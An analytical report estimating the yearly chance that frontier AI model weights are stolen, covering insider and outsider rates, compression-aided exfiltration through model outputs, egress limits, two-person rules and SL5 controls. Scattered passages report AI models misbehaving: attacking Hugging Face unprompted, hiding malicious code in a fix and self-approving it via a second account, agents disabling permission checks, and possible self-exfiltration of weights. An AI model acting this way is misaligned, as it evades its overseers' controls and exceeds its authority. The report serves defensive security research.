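It is less certain whether they would want to. Banerjee guesses that some countries might pay more than $100 million for a stolen model, but doubts it would be worth much if published models were only a couple of months behind. A thief would also struggle to profit from selling access to the model, because the developer has more chips and lower costs. The model would be worth more to steal if the developer hadn't released it and it greatly sped up AI research, since a rival could then use it to catch up.

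Banerjee adds that a thief might get only one chance, because developers would tighten security after a theft, but that many chances wouldn't be surprising either. A careful thief seems more likely to get many, since developers react only to thefts they notice. A country that wanted to keep up with the best models would need many chances, because each stolen model would soon fall behind.

### Brundage's case for optimism

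Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that weights could be an exception to the generally poor record of keeping digital secrets. He wrote the essay soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025. "Security doomers" are people who think that protecting AI systems from states is impossible or would slow research too much to be worthwhile.

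Brundage concedes much of their argument. Attackers have many ways in and need only one success. Chinese hackers stole millions of applications for American security clearances. Stuxnet, a cyberattack that reportedly cost about a billion dollars, hit Iran's well-guarded Natanz uranium plant. Companies also can't accept security that halves the speed of their research or drives their researchers to a competitor. They can't require clearances for everyone because so many of their key people are foreign citizens.

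The proposal is to concentrate on protecting the weights of the most capable models. Brundage thinks most algorithmic secrets are too costly to protect, because an engineer can pass one on in a sentence or two. Weights take up terabytes, and almost nobody needs direct access to them, even for research. A data centre could therefore let questions and answers through and block everything else. Several people would have to approve any transfer of the weights, and hired attackers would test the defences repeatedly.

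Brundage thinks nuclear weapons and certain cryptographic keys show that owners can protect something very valuable and still use it. Governments and companies could share the cost of developing the security technology. Brundage aims to make stealing the weights much more expensive than training an equivalent model.

That is a more realistic goal than preventing all theft, but it doesn't address some kinds of thieves. An employee can copy a file for almost nothing if the controls fail. A terrorist group couldn't train a frontier model however much it spent, so the comparison with training costs wouldn't deter it. Export controls also make training more expensive in China, so Brundage's standard requires stronger security against Chinese thieves.

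### Does size protect the weights?

Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) makes the argument from size more precise. With a tight enough limit on outgoing data, the weights might be too large to get out even if an attacker completely controlled the developer's servers. The limit would have to leave room for the model's answers to customers.

A thief could respond by shrinking the file. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, studied an intruder who already controls a server and has to hide the weights in the model's ordinary output. They assume the defender has the same chance, *p*, of noticing the transfer each day, so the thief's chance of success is (1 − *p*)ᵀ, where *T* is the number of days the transfer takes.

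Suppose the full file takes 160 days to send and the defender has a 1% chance of noticing each day. The thief then succeeds about 20% of the time. Compressing the file to a sixteenth of its size cuts the transfer to ten days and raises the chance of success to about 90%.

Developers already compress models, but they need the result to run quickly. A thief can compress a model further and repair the damage with extra training. Brown and colleagues tested this by reducing a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight. They repaired it with about 0.01% as much data as its original training had used, and it lost only 1.6% of its accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test. When they repeated the repair on random weights, the result did no better than guessing, so the compressed file had preserved information from the original model.

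Their results for a larger model were worse. It had seven billion weights, compressed to 1.52 bits each, and received much less repair training. It scored 48.5%, compared with about 70% for the original and 25% for guessing. Brown and colleagues suggest that still larger models may be easier to compress, possibly to 1/160 of their original size. They base this on how closely the compressed numbers match the originals, which is weaker evidence than a working compressed model.

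Frontier models may also be less compressible. Kimi K3 already uses about four and a half bits per weight, so reducing it to 1.15 would make the file only about four times smaller. In the example above, the transfer would then take 40 days and have a 67% chance of success. Compression therefore weakens the argument from size considerably, even if the sixteenfold figure is too high for the models that matter most.

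The assumption that each day of a transfer brings a new chance of catching the thief may be a bigger problem. It makes a slow transfer risky for the thief, but at the NSA and the CIA, monitoring that missed the copying at first kept missing it. If there were a 50% chance that the monitoring couldn't detect the transfer at all, the thief would succeed at least half the time, however large the file. File size also gives little protection against someone who can plug in a drive, as Peter Williams did at Trenchant. Brown and colleagues leave such thieves out of their model.

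### Keys, vaults and shared costs

Brundage's best counterexample is the private keys of root certificate authorities, the organisations whose digital signatures are the ultimate basis for verifying websites' identities. These keys are digital, easy to copy unnoticed and extremely valuable, yet their owners routinely keep them safe. But a key is so small that its owner can lock it in a small tamper-resistant device, keep it offline and use it only occasionally. The weights of a popular model have to be spread across many chips that run all day.

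Keys in constant use are a closer comparison to weights, and there has been at least one important theft. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials. A US government review board reported the following year that Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

Brundage compares well-protected weights to a memory stick in a safe at the bottom of a deep vault, with approved traffic still passing in and out. RAND later judged that SL5 is achievable for running finished models, which supports part of this comparison. Such protection would be hardest for a popular product, which needs copies in many places, and easier for an unreleased model that runs at one site.

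The technology Brundage most wants is confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it. It wasn't ready for models of this size when Brundage wrote. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also proposes protecting weights through hardware, but it still calls defending them against the strongest attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security.

Sharing the cost has proved difficult too. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, some measures that the company had promised to take by itself are now only recommendations for the whole industry. That fits Brundage's view that one company can't afford everything alone, and it means some protections may have to wait until competitors or governments act.

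Rivals may not need the weights if they can train their own models on a developer's outputs, a method called distillation. Brundage says people sometimes overstate its effect, and Brown and colleagues note that the resulting models usually perform much worse than the original. But in September 2026, American security agencies warned that six Chinese companies had used distillation on a large scale to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A company that can get most of what it wants this way has less reason to risk stealing the weights, though one that finds the distilled model too weak may want them even more.

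Giving up on protecting most algorithmic secrets also carries a risk. RAND reports that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival that learned several years of such improvements could train much better models on its existing chips, even without obtaining anyone's weights.

Brundage makes a good case that developers could protect weights better than agencies have protected documents. But the NSA and the CIA also knew of safeguards that they failed to put in place. A developer deserves a lower risk estimate than the agencies' record suggests if it has tested its transfer limits against skilled attackers and blocked portable drives for everyone, but not if it relies on the size of the file for protection.

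## What theft rate for weights do these records imply?

If intelligence agencies' losses are a fair guide, and a quarter of thefts become known, a developer with about 300 people who can reach the weights has roughly a 7.5% chance of having them stolen in a given year. The chance is below 1% on more optimistic readings of the same records and near 50% on more pessimistic ones. The calculation excludes contraband rates because they measure a steady flow of small items, not the chance of a single theft.

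### The formula

Suppose each person with access has the same small chance *a* of copying the weights in a year, *N* people have access, and outsiders succeed at a rate of *b* a year. The hazard rate, or expected number of thefts per year, is then *aN* + *b*. The chance of at least one theft in *T* years is

1 − exp(−(*aN* + *b*)*T*)

If *x* thefts are expected, the chance of none is exp(−*x*). A hazard rate of 0.1 per year therefore gives a 9.5% chance of at least one theft in one year and 39% in five. The five-year figure is below 50% because the expected number of thefts, 0.5, includes repeat thefts from the same developer.

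The formula assumes that the hazard rate stays constant and that one theft doesn't affect the next. Neither is quite true, since one stolen password can lead to several thefts, and a developer that discovers a theft will probably tighten its security. The formula also leaves out accidental releases and AI models that copy their own weights.

### The insider rate

Among people with top secret clearances, about 1 in 1.4 million is known to begin spying each year. If 25% of spies are caught, the true rate is 1 in 350,000. Nobody has measured a detection rate for stolen secrets, so the 25%, and the 10% and 80% used below, come from Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling.

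If 1 in 350,000 insiders steals weights each year, a group of 300 would produce about one theft every 1,200 years. That is hard to reconcile with expert opinion. *AI Security Priorities* ranks insiders among the most significant risks for weight theft, and the experts RAND consulted largely agreed.

The bulk thefts from the NSA and the CIA also suggest a higher rate. Insiders committed four of the five known bulk thefts in the 2010s. Assuming 60,000 people at the two agencies had access, the known rate of insider theft was 1 in 150,000 a year, about nine times the known spying rate. Part of the gap exists because the thefts include those by Harold Martin and Nghia Pho, who took secrets home but were not convicted of passing them to anyone.

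Developers also can't vet people as governments do. *AI Security Priorities* describes workers who got remote IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated pictures. Some ran "laptop farms" to reach company systems. The paper warns that ordinary background checks may not stop these workers.

The highest estimate comes from Dean (2025) in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress. Dean assumes that about 1,000 people at the leading American developer had access to sensitive research in late 2024 and that 0.5% of them, or five people, were leaking it to China. Dean says this roughly matches the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people in the Manhattan Project. Ten participants in a security workshop gave a similar estimate. They saw a 51% chance that at least one of 200 carefully selected researchers on an American government project would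 be a spy or under coercion, which works out at 0.36% per person.

These are shares of people compromised at one moment. Dividing them by the average time a spy stays in place gives a yearly rate. If that average is five years, 0.5% works out to one new spy a year for every 1,000 people, which is 350 times the corrected rate from the clearance record.

The Manhattan Project probably exaggerates the risk. It is a single case, famous partly because of its spies, and some of its scientists sympathised with the Soviet Union, then an ally. Dean's figure also covers people who leak research ideas, which they can carry in their heads, and fewer of them could copy several terabytes. But even most people with top secret clearances probably know little that a foreign government would pay much for, while a frontier developer has a small group whom a rival state has strong reason to approach. The theft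 rate among the people closest to the weights is probably well above 1 in 350,000.

### The outside rate

Of the five bulk thefts, only the Shadow Brokers' theft of NSA hacking tools can go into *b*, because insiders committed the other four and including those would count them twice. Its origin is unknown. If outsiders did it, the NSA and the CIA suffered one known outside theft in the 52 agency-years from 2000 to 2025, or 0.019 per agency per year. Dividing by a detection rate of 25% gives 0.077.

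One theft is too few to estimate *b* precisely. Allowing only for chance, it is compatible with an expected number of thefts between 0.03 and 5.6, so *b* could plausibly be as low as 0.002 or as high as 0.43. If the thief was an insider, the record contains no known outside theft.

Developers also differ from intelligence agencies in ways that affect *b*. Weights can stay on the developer's servers, whereas hacking tools have to leave an agency's network to be used, which lowers *b* for developers. But developers' systems are more exposed than the agencies' closed networks and reportedly reach SL3 at best, which raises it. A developer that attracts the same attackers probably faces a higher rate than the agencies did.

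### Results for one year and five

The table shows three combinations of assumptions.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 25% | 10% |
| Known insider rate per person-year | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 83,000 |
| People with access | 50 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Expected insider thefts per year | 0.00004 | 0.0009 | 0.12 |
| Known outside thefts | 1 in 170 agency-years | 1 in 52 agency-years | 1 in 20 agency-years |
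| Expected outside thefts per year | 0.007 | 0.077 | 0.5 |
| **Chance of theft in one year** | **0.7%** | **7.5%** | **46%** |
| **Chance of theft in five years** | **3.6%** | **32%** | **96%** |

The low case spreads the Shadow Brokers theft over all 17 American intelligence agencies in the 2010s and assumes a developer that gives only 50 people access to the weights. The high case includes only the NSA and the CIA in that decade and uses the rate at which agencies report leaks, which assumes that everyone who leaks a secret would also copy the weights. Each case's assumptions all push the rate in the same direction, which is unlikely in practice, so a rate near the middle is more plausible than one near either end.

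The last row also gives the chance that at least one of five developers loses its weights in a given year, because five developers facing the same risk for one year have as much exposure as one developer has in five years. In the middle case, that chance is 32%.

Splitting the hazard rate into *aN* and *b* assumes that insider risk grows in proportion to the number of people with access. But a valuable target might attract the same number of thefts however many people have access. All five thefts in 52 agency-years would then count towards a developer's theft rate, and the same 25% detection rate would give a 32% chance of theft a year. That seems too high for a company where a few hundred people can reach the weights, since the agencies had tens of thousands of staff, but the companies' weaker security makes it more plausible.

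### What the clean record rules out

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, and none at a leading developer has become public since. If five developers each held valuable weights for four years, that is 20 developer-years without a known theft.

By the rule of three, when no events have occurred in *n* units of exposure, the true rate is unlikely to be above 3/*n*. If three events had been expected, the chance of seeing none would be only 5%. With no known thefts in 20 developer-years, the limit is 3/20, or 0.15 known thefts per developer per year.

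That limit applies only to thefts that become known. If a quarter of thefts become known, the limit on all thefts is 0.6 a year, and the chance of a theft in any one year is at most 45%. If a tenth do, the limit is 1.5 a year and the chance is at most 78%. The clean record is therefore compatible with almost any rate an analyst might seriously propose.

Even 20 developer-years may be too many, because the models of 2022 were much less tempting to steal than today's. If only the last two years count, the upper limit on the rate of known thefts doubles to 0.3 per developer-year. The limit also depends on whether leaks count as thefts. RAND counts at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two (Meta's LLaMA and the Mistral model). Including one would raise the limit from 0.15 to 0.24.

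The absence of known thefts slightly favours lower rates. The chance of no known theft in 20 developer-years is 89% in the low case, 68% in the middle case and 29% in the high case. If the three cases started out equally likely, their probabilities are now about 48%, 37% and 16%.

The absence of reported thefts is stronger evidence of a low theft rate if thefts are likely to be detected. The ten workshop participants put the chance that the American government would discover a state's theft of weights within a month at 47%. Dean adjusts that estimate upwards. But the government might not tell anyone, so the public should be less likely to learn of a theft. Banerjee, in *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, suggests that developers could train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase so that they could recognise a stolen copy, though this wouldn't reveal a copy that the thief kept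 private.

Anthropic's experience is a reason not to assume a high detection rate. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an outside tip in April 2026 alerted the company to contractors' unauthorised access to its models. After finding a separate failure in its misuse filters, Anthropic wrote that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

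### Why layers of protection may not multiply

The rate of outside theft is the number of serious attempts per year multiplied by the share that succeed. Developers try to reduce that share with several independent layers of protection. If three layers each stop 90% of attempts, the share that gets past all of them is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. With ten attempts a year, the yearly chance of a theft would be about 1%.

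This multiplication is valid only if the layers fail for unrelated reasons. A common-cause failure is one event that defeats several layers at once, such as the theft of an administrator's account that controls all of them. If there is a 5% chance of such an event, the share that gets through is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, roughly 50 times the 0.1% expected without it.

The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of layers, including the two, four and eight that RAND specifies for SL3, SL4 and SL5.

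| Number of layers | If failures are independent | With a 5% chance of a common-cause failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (SL3) | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 4 (SL4) | 0.01% | 5.0% |
| 8 (SL5) | 0.000001% | 5.0% |

Past the second or third layer, almost all the remaining risk comes from the common cause, so another layer helps little unless it also makes that cause less likely. The 5% is only an illustration, but the pattern would be the same at 1%.

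Anthropic's monitoring missed two incidents, though neither was a theft of weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the setting that switched off the company's biological-misuse filters for contractors also switched off the record of what those filters would have flagged, so the logs didn't reveal the gap for 11 months. In the other incident, old instructions led an AI agent to start more agents with their permission checks disabled, on computers holding very sensitive resources. Anthropic's automated monitoring didn't cover these agents, and staff found out because one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

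The yearly risk also depends on whether a common-cause failure occurs separately in each attempt or persists across attempts. If each of ten attempts in a year has its own 5% chance of meeting one, the yearly chance of theft is about 41%. If there is instead a 5% chance that the developer has a lasting flaw that every attacker can exploit, the yearly chance is only about 6%. A lasting flaw seems more realistic, given how long the filters were off. In that case, most developers would be fairly safe and a few would be very vulnerable without knowing it, a difference that the average risk would not show.

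Layers also protect only the routes they cover. RAND warns that thieves can still take the weights from a less secure copy even when the rest of a developer's security is comprehensive. If the main copy has three layers and a forgotten backup has one, a thief who tries both has about a 10% chance of success, nearly all of it from the backup.

### How attackers' use of AI could raise the outside rate

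In July 2025, about 50 experts met in Washington to discuss AI and hacking. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), they broadly agreed that AI had so far helped attackers only incrementally. Criminals were making plenty of money with old methods and had little reason to build new tools.

That judgment was out of date within about a year. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face on their own during testing in July 2026. The same month, the UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models, without their normal safeguards. In ten runs, models acted against real targets on the internet. One hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix, then used a second account it controlled to approve the change. A human thief could use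 the same trick against any rule that requires two people to approve a request, if the system can't verify that the second person is real.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) found that AI lets attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. CyberScoop summarised the findings as showing that AI had removed the skill advantage of state-sponsored hackers over lone criminals. In one operation that Anthropic disrupted, Chinese undergraduates produced tools for exploiting software flaws. None of these people is known to have targeted weights, but if ordinary criminals can do what only states used to do, a developer at SL3 faces many more capable attackers than the level's designers assumed.

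AI could increase both the number of theft attempts and the share that succeed. Doubling both would quadruple *b* and raise the middle estimate from 7.5% to 27% a year. If *b* instead doubled every year from its present value, the chance of theft within five years would be 91%, compared with 32% if it stayed constant.

Anthropic's August report gives other reasons to expect *b* to rise. The company keeps adding data centres from suppliers whose security varies. Stricter customer checks and defences against distillation make it harder to get a model's abilities without stealing its weights, which makes theft relatively more attractive.

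Defenders also use AI, and some of the experts in Washington expected it to find and fix software flaws faster than attackers could exploit them. Attackers would then concentrate on deceiving people with fake voices, fake video and better phishing messages. That would reduce *b*, but it could raise *a*, because insiders include people whom an attacker has tricked or pressured.

An AI model might also take its own weights, which neither *a* nor *b* covers. Dean put the chance that the leading American developer's best model could do this below 1% for December 2026 and at 30% for December 2027, though the later figure is conditional on the scenario's extremely fast progress. In September 2026, 14 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July…* gave a 7% chance that investigators would confirm that the models behind the Hugging Face attack had taken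 OpenAI's weights. The question requires public confirmation by the end of the year, so the forecasters may put the chance that the models took the weights above 7%.

### Which assumptions matter most

Each row of the table changes one input to the middle case, which gives 7.5% a year, and leaves the others alone.

| Input | Favourable value | Chance in one year | Unfavourable value | Chance in one year |
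|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 2.4% | 10% | 18% |
| Agencies used for *b* | All 17, 2010s | 2.4% | NSA and CIA, 2010s | 18% |
| People with access | 50 | 7.4% | 1,000 | 7.7% |
| True insider rate per person-year | 1 in 1.4 million | 7.4% | 1 in 1,000 | 31% |
| Effect of AI on *b* | Halves it | 3.9% | Quadruples it | 27% |

At the insider rate from the clearance record, the number of people with access makes almost no difference to the chance of theft. At the rate implied by Dean's assumptions, cutting access from 300 people to 30 would lower the yearly chance of theft from 31% to 10%. RAND's experts may have disagreed about such cuts partly because they differed on how likely any one employee is to steal.

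The assumed detection rate and the choice of agencies each change the estimated theft rate about sevenfold, and more research on the known cases won't settle either. Two careful analysts could estimate 2% and 30% without an arithmetic mistake.

These results are a range of plausible rates, not a measurement, which would require counting thefts of weights among developers with known levels of security. The 7.5% comes from one theft of hacking tools by an unknown person, a detection rate borrowed from an estimate of chip smuggling, and a count of spies in government jobs. It includes a decimal place only so that readers can check the arithmetic. The estimate is still useful for judging other claims. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand a year has to explain why a developer would be much safer than the low case, which already assumes that 80% of thefts become known and that only 50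 people can access the weights.

### What forecasters expect

In November 2024, organisers of an AI security workshop in Berkeley asked whether a state would most likely steal a frontier model's weights from an American company before 2030. Of the 27 people who answered, 21 agreed, four were neutral and two disagreed, according to Dean. The 78% agreement is a share of respondents, not a probability of theft. If "most likely" means more than 50%, and five American developers have weights worth stealing, the view of those who agreed implies a hazard rate of at least 0.027 a year for each developer.

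The middle case has a hazard rate of only 0.078 per developer per year, but that gives an 86% chance that at least one of five developers loses its weights within five years. This fits what most of the participants believed. However, people who attend a workshop on AI security may be more worried than other experts, and the middle case also includes thieves who don't work for a state.

In Dean's scenario, China steals the best American model in early 2027. The forecast also put the leading American developer at about the third security level in December 2026, close to the level that OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly reached. Reaching a level may protect a developer less than it seems to, because Dean defines it as a 95% chance of stopping one attempt of less than two months by an attacker of the matching class. If such an attacker made six attempts in a year, each with an independent 5%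 chance of success, the chance of at least one theft would be 26%.

Traders on a small play-money market were more pessimistic. In May 2026, Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of…* gave a 41% chance that Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would disclose a theft of model weights before 2027. Over the remaining seven or eight months, that works out to about 0.2 disclosed thefts per developer a year, above the upper limit of 0.15 implied by the clean record. The traders' estimate was probably too high. One trader who bet against a disclosure put the chance at about 25%, because an attack would have to succeed, the thief would have to take the weights and not just code or data, and the company would have to announce it.

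An earlier forecast gave a much lower chance of a leak. In May 2022 Meta released a language model called OPT-175B but gave the full weights only to approved researchers. Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022) asked whether they would leak by the start of 2023. The 57 forecasters gave a 1% chance, and the weights didn't leak. That is weak evidence for the 1% figure, since no leak was also the likely outcome if the true chance was 10%. Meta used much the same arrangement for its next family of models, LLaMA, and those weights leaked about two months after the question closed.

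## Which control layers could hold for weights, and at what cost?

To get below the middle estimate of 7.5% a year, a developer needs controls that keep working after the first audit. In the prison and intelligence records, some controls held, but many were written into policy and never put into practice.

### Fewer people, fewer machines and a second signature

After Manning's leaks, the Pentagon disabled writing to discs and drives on most machines on the network she had copied from. The later thefts from the CIA and Trenchant, which had no such limits, suggest that this was the right decision. The equivalent for weights is to keep the file on a few machines and let everyone else use the model through a restricted interface.

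The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues takes this furthest. It confines the weights to "Weight Enclaves", groups of isolated machines that each sit in a single building. The machines run only tested and digitally signed software, so nobody can type in new code and run it there. That would stop an ordinary employee with a drive or a hacker who has taken over an employee's laptop. It would not stop the people who maintain the machines if they worked together, and a forgotten copy elsewhere would make the arrangement pointless.

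Two-person approval has the best record of any control in this comparison for nuclear weapons, and one of the worst at the NSA. No one is known to have stolen a complete nuclear weapon, and American rules forbid leaving anyone alone with one. But five years after Snowden's leaks, the NSA was still not using its two-person rule properly. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to weights, as one of more than 100 security controls. It also said it allowed only approved programs to run on staff computers.

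A second signature protects against one dishonest person, so it matters who picks the second signer. If 300 people can approve requests, including a thief and one accomplice, a thief who can choose the approver will always succeed. If the system picks at random from the other 299, the chance of getting the accomplice is 1 in 299. It is more likely that an honest approver signs without checking the request, or that the thief controls a second account. Thiergart and colleagues want cryptography to enforce the rule, for example by splitting a key so that neither person can act alone.

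### Limits on what can leave

Monitoring missed Snowden's copying, but an egress limit doesn't depend on anyone noticing, because it slows a large file down in any case.

The table shows how long it would take to transfer a two-terabyte file out at three speeds. The last two columns use the range from Brown and colleagues' compression study, which reports that a thief could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100.

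| Outgoing limit | Full file | Shrunk 16 times | Shrunk 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 28 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5.1 years | 116 days | 18.5 days |

At 10 megabits per second, compression cuts the time needed to transfer stolen weights from more than two weeks to a day or less. A security team that needs several days to investigate an odd traffic pattern would be too late to stop the transfer.

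The right-hand column is much less certain than the middle one. When Brown and colleagues shrank their 1.5-billion-weight model about 28 times, its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 56.5% to 48.4%, and they did not run such a test at 100 times compression. Both columns are based on weights stored at sixteen bits each. For a model already as compact as Kimi K3, the transfer at 10 megabits would take almost five days.

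A developer can respond by lowering the limit, but not below what its customers need. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million users who each receive ten pages of text a day. That comes to about 280 megabits per second, enough to carry two terabytes in 16 hours if a thief could use all of it. A thief would get only a small share, because blocking all customers' answers would be noticeable.

The type of product matters even more. The same study models a theft in which the intruder controls 200,000 accounts and can hide one bit of stolen data in every ten bits of output. Stealing a GPT-4-sized file would take about 6,000 days through text alone, 118 days if each user also received one picture a day, and six days with half an hour of speech as well. Shrinking the file 32-fold would cut the text-only time to about 190 days and the time for text and pictures to under four. A developer could therefore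 slow a theft considerably by keeping the language model's servers apart from those that produce images and sound, as the study suggests.

Compression can help the defender too. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its answers more briefly, then compressed the result to about 3% of the original size. For the 100 million users above, this would lower the necessary limit from 280 to about 8 megabits per second. The full file would then need 22 days instead of 16 hours. A thief who shrank the file to a sixteenth of its size would still need 33 hours, so compression would help the defender slightly more than the thief.

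The drawback is that customers get a reworded answer. The paper's title refers to a more extreme method, in which a small model outside the boundary asks a large one ten yes-or-no questions and then improves its own answer. On problems that only the stronger models had solved, this corrected between 7% and 72% of the small model's wrong answers, depending on the test. But the small model often did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, and on one hard mathematics test it did better. Much of the gain therefore came from extra thinking, and ten yes-or-no answers cannot yet replace the large model's full answer.

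Anthropic described its egress limits in 2025 as preliminary. It hoped eventually to set them so low that a thief would struggle to get the weights out undetected, even after breaking into most of its systems. As a side benefit, setting limits forced it to find out where its data was going. Thiergart and colleagues propose building the limit into hardware, so that an intruder who controls the software can't raise it. They admit that this works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave. A model that does research around the clock may produce a great deal of output, so they suggest keeping systems that use a lot of data inside the enclave and sending out only results.

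Another defence, called "inference verification", checks that each answer is one the model would really have given. It is meant to stop thieves from hiding any data in the model's answers. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had a prototype working on real customer traffic. While building it, the company began digitally signing all internal traffic that carries model output, and the signing has caught one harmless glitch. This shows that signing can detect a rare error, but not that either measure would catch a skilled thief.

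An egress limit still has to go together with blocked ports and searches for drives, and prisons show how easily searches lapse.

### Encryption, logs and decoys

Confidential computing would keep the weights encrypted until they are inside the AI chip, so even a system administrator like Snowden could not read them.

Current chips don't fully achieve this. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the server's main processor for part of their protection, and that manufacturers don't promise their chips will withstand physical attacks. Current designs also can't prevent a thief from combining several permitted operations to extract data that no single operation would release. New security features take years to design into a chip, so a developer that wants them in 2029 has to persuade its suppliers now.

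Logging is cheaper, and without it the CIA couldn't establish how much it had lost. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central records of all its critical development work and uses AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems. But logs can have gaps, and one such gap hid the failure of Anthropic's misuse filters.

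A decoy can alert defenders to intrusions that ordinary logs miss. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes a fake model file that the security team leaves where no honest employee would need to look. If someone loads it, code inside the file contacts a monitoring service, which raises an alert. The method needs almost no upkeep, which is an advantage given how many prison scanners were broken. But a thief who opens the file on a computer without an internet connection triggers no alert, and this version of the method doesn't work with safer file formats that can't contain code. NVIDIA presents decoys as a supplement to prevention.

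### Changing the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues tested three defences that alter the weights, with mixed results.

One measure was extra training to make a model harder to compress. It made the compressed weights only 3% to 10% larger, which would lengthen the 28-hour transfer in the table to about 29 to 31 hours.

Another defence continually changed the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days wouldn't fit together. The researchers found that a thief could largely undo the changes for a single layer of a small model, but that undoing them for the whole model was much harder. This defence may therefore be more useful than they concluded, though it isn't yet safe to rely on.

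They preferred a forensic watermark, a hidden code in the weights that records when and where each copy was made. Adding one to a layer took a tenth of a second. If a stolen copy surfaced, the developer could prove ownership and learn which data centre it came from. Users recognised Mistral's leaked model only by its answers, which couldn't have revealed where the copy was taken from.

The watermark's code survived further training on 1.2 million tokens without an error. That is a mild test, because the same researchers used about a billion tokens to repair their compressed 1.5-billion-weight model. They also didn't test whether a thief could remove the watermark on purpose. The watermark is useful only if the developer can examine the stolen copy, which a government running it in secret would never allow.

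### Can companies vet their staff well enough?

Most known spies seem to have started spying only after they were hired, so a developer needs to keep vetting people after hiring them. Private companies find this harder than governments do.

Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers. The lowest requires basic background checks. The highest adds interviews with the employee and their references, close monitoring of work on sensitive systems, and restrictions that continue after the employee leaves. People in the top tier could enter the secure rooms without an escort, but only in pairs. Everyone else, including repair staff, would need an escort throughout.

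The draft calls this vetting the closest a company can feasibly get to government clearances, but leaves open whether it is strong enough. Nevo suggests that the government design the screening and, if necessary, make exceptions to employment law, as it already has for nuclear plants. We can't tell from the clearance record how much vetting would reduce theft, and Trenchant trusted Peter Williams enough to let him oversee the inquiry into his own thefts. It is therefore safer to add vetting to technical limits than to relax those limits for people who have passed it.

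### What SL5 would require

SL5 combines nearly all these layers. The task force behind the draft is a non-profit that works with security staff from AI companies, former officials and data-centre operators. By its target date of 2028 or 2029, developers should be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Buildings and chips take years, so the first version of the draft, from March 2026, covers only measures that developers have to start early:

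- a network with no connection to the outside world
- hardware limits on what leaves each enclave
- rooms with shielding against stray radio signals, interlocking double doors and no wireless devices
- two encryption devices from different manufacturers, one after the other, on every link between sites

The last of these directly addresses common-cause failures, because a flaw in one manufacturer's device is unlikely to exist in the other's.

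Research would slow down, though it is hard to measure by how much. Engineers could no longer try quick changes on the machines that hold the weights, because all code would need to be tested and signed first. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, because such training normally exchanges data over fast networks, and people would have to carry anything above the egress limit between enclaves on encrypted drives. The draft suggests exchanging updates this way once a day but calls the idea speculative. Its proposals do leave researchers more freedom outside the enclaves, where AI systems could run experiments on confined machines.

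Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, its public list of safety goals, shows how the company's view of isolated networks changed during 2026. In May it doubted they were feasible within one to two years, and it postponed a prototype from May to September to work on more ordinary security. By October it had built test environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to start running finished models in isolation soon. It had put little effort into the physical security to match, and the roadmap gives no figure for lost productivity. Anthropic's experience fits RAND's finding that isolation is easier for running models than for training them.

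Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and SL5 is meant for models that capable. The company aims to broadly harden its internal systems by July 2027, but that would still leave it short of SL5. If both forecasts are right, the models most tempting to steal will exist for a year or more before anyone can protect them at that level.

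Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. He would begin with small pilot sites that only run finished models. These sites could also house a model in an emergency if it turned out to be dangerous after training.

### Who should pay?

Many people who want stronger security don't think one company should adopt SL5 by itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if careful developers pause to add protection while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. It therefore recommends security close to RAND's SL4 for the whole industry once models can automate AI research or replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological weapons, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to adopting that security alone.

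*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 post from the blog AI Lab Watch, agrees that even a safety-focused company shouldn't adopt SL5 unilaterally. But it adds that, in return, such a company should have clearly better security than its rivals, be ready to prove it, say openly that haste is making everyone less secure, and try to negotiate a common standard.

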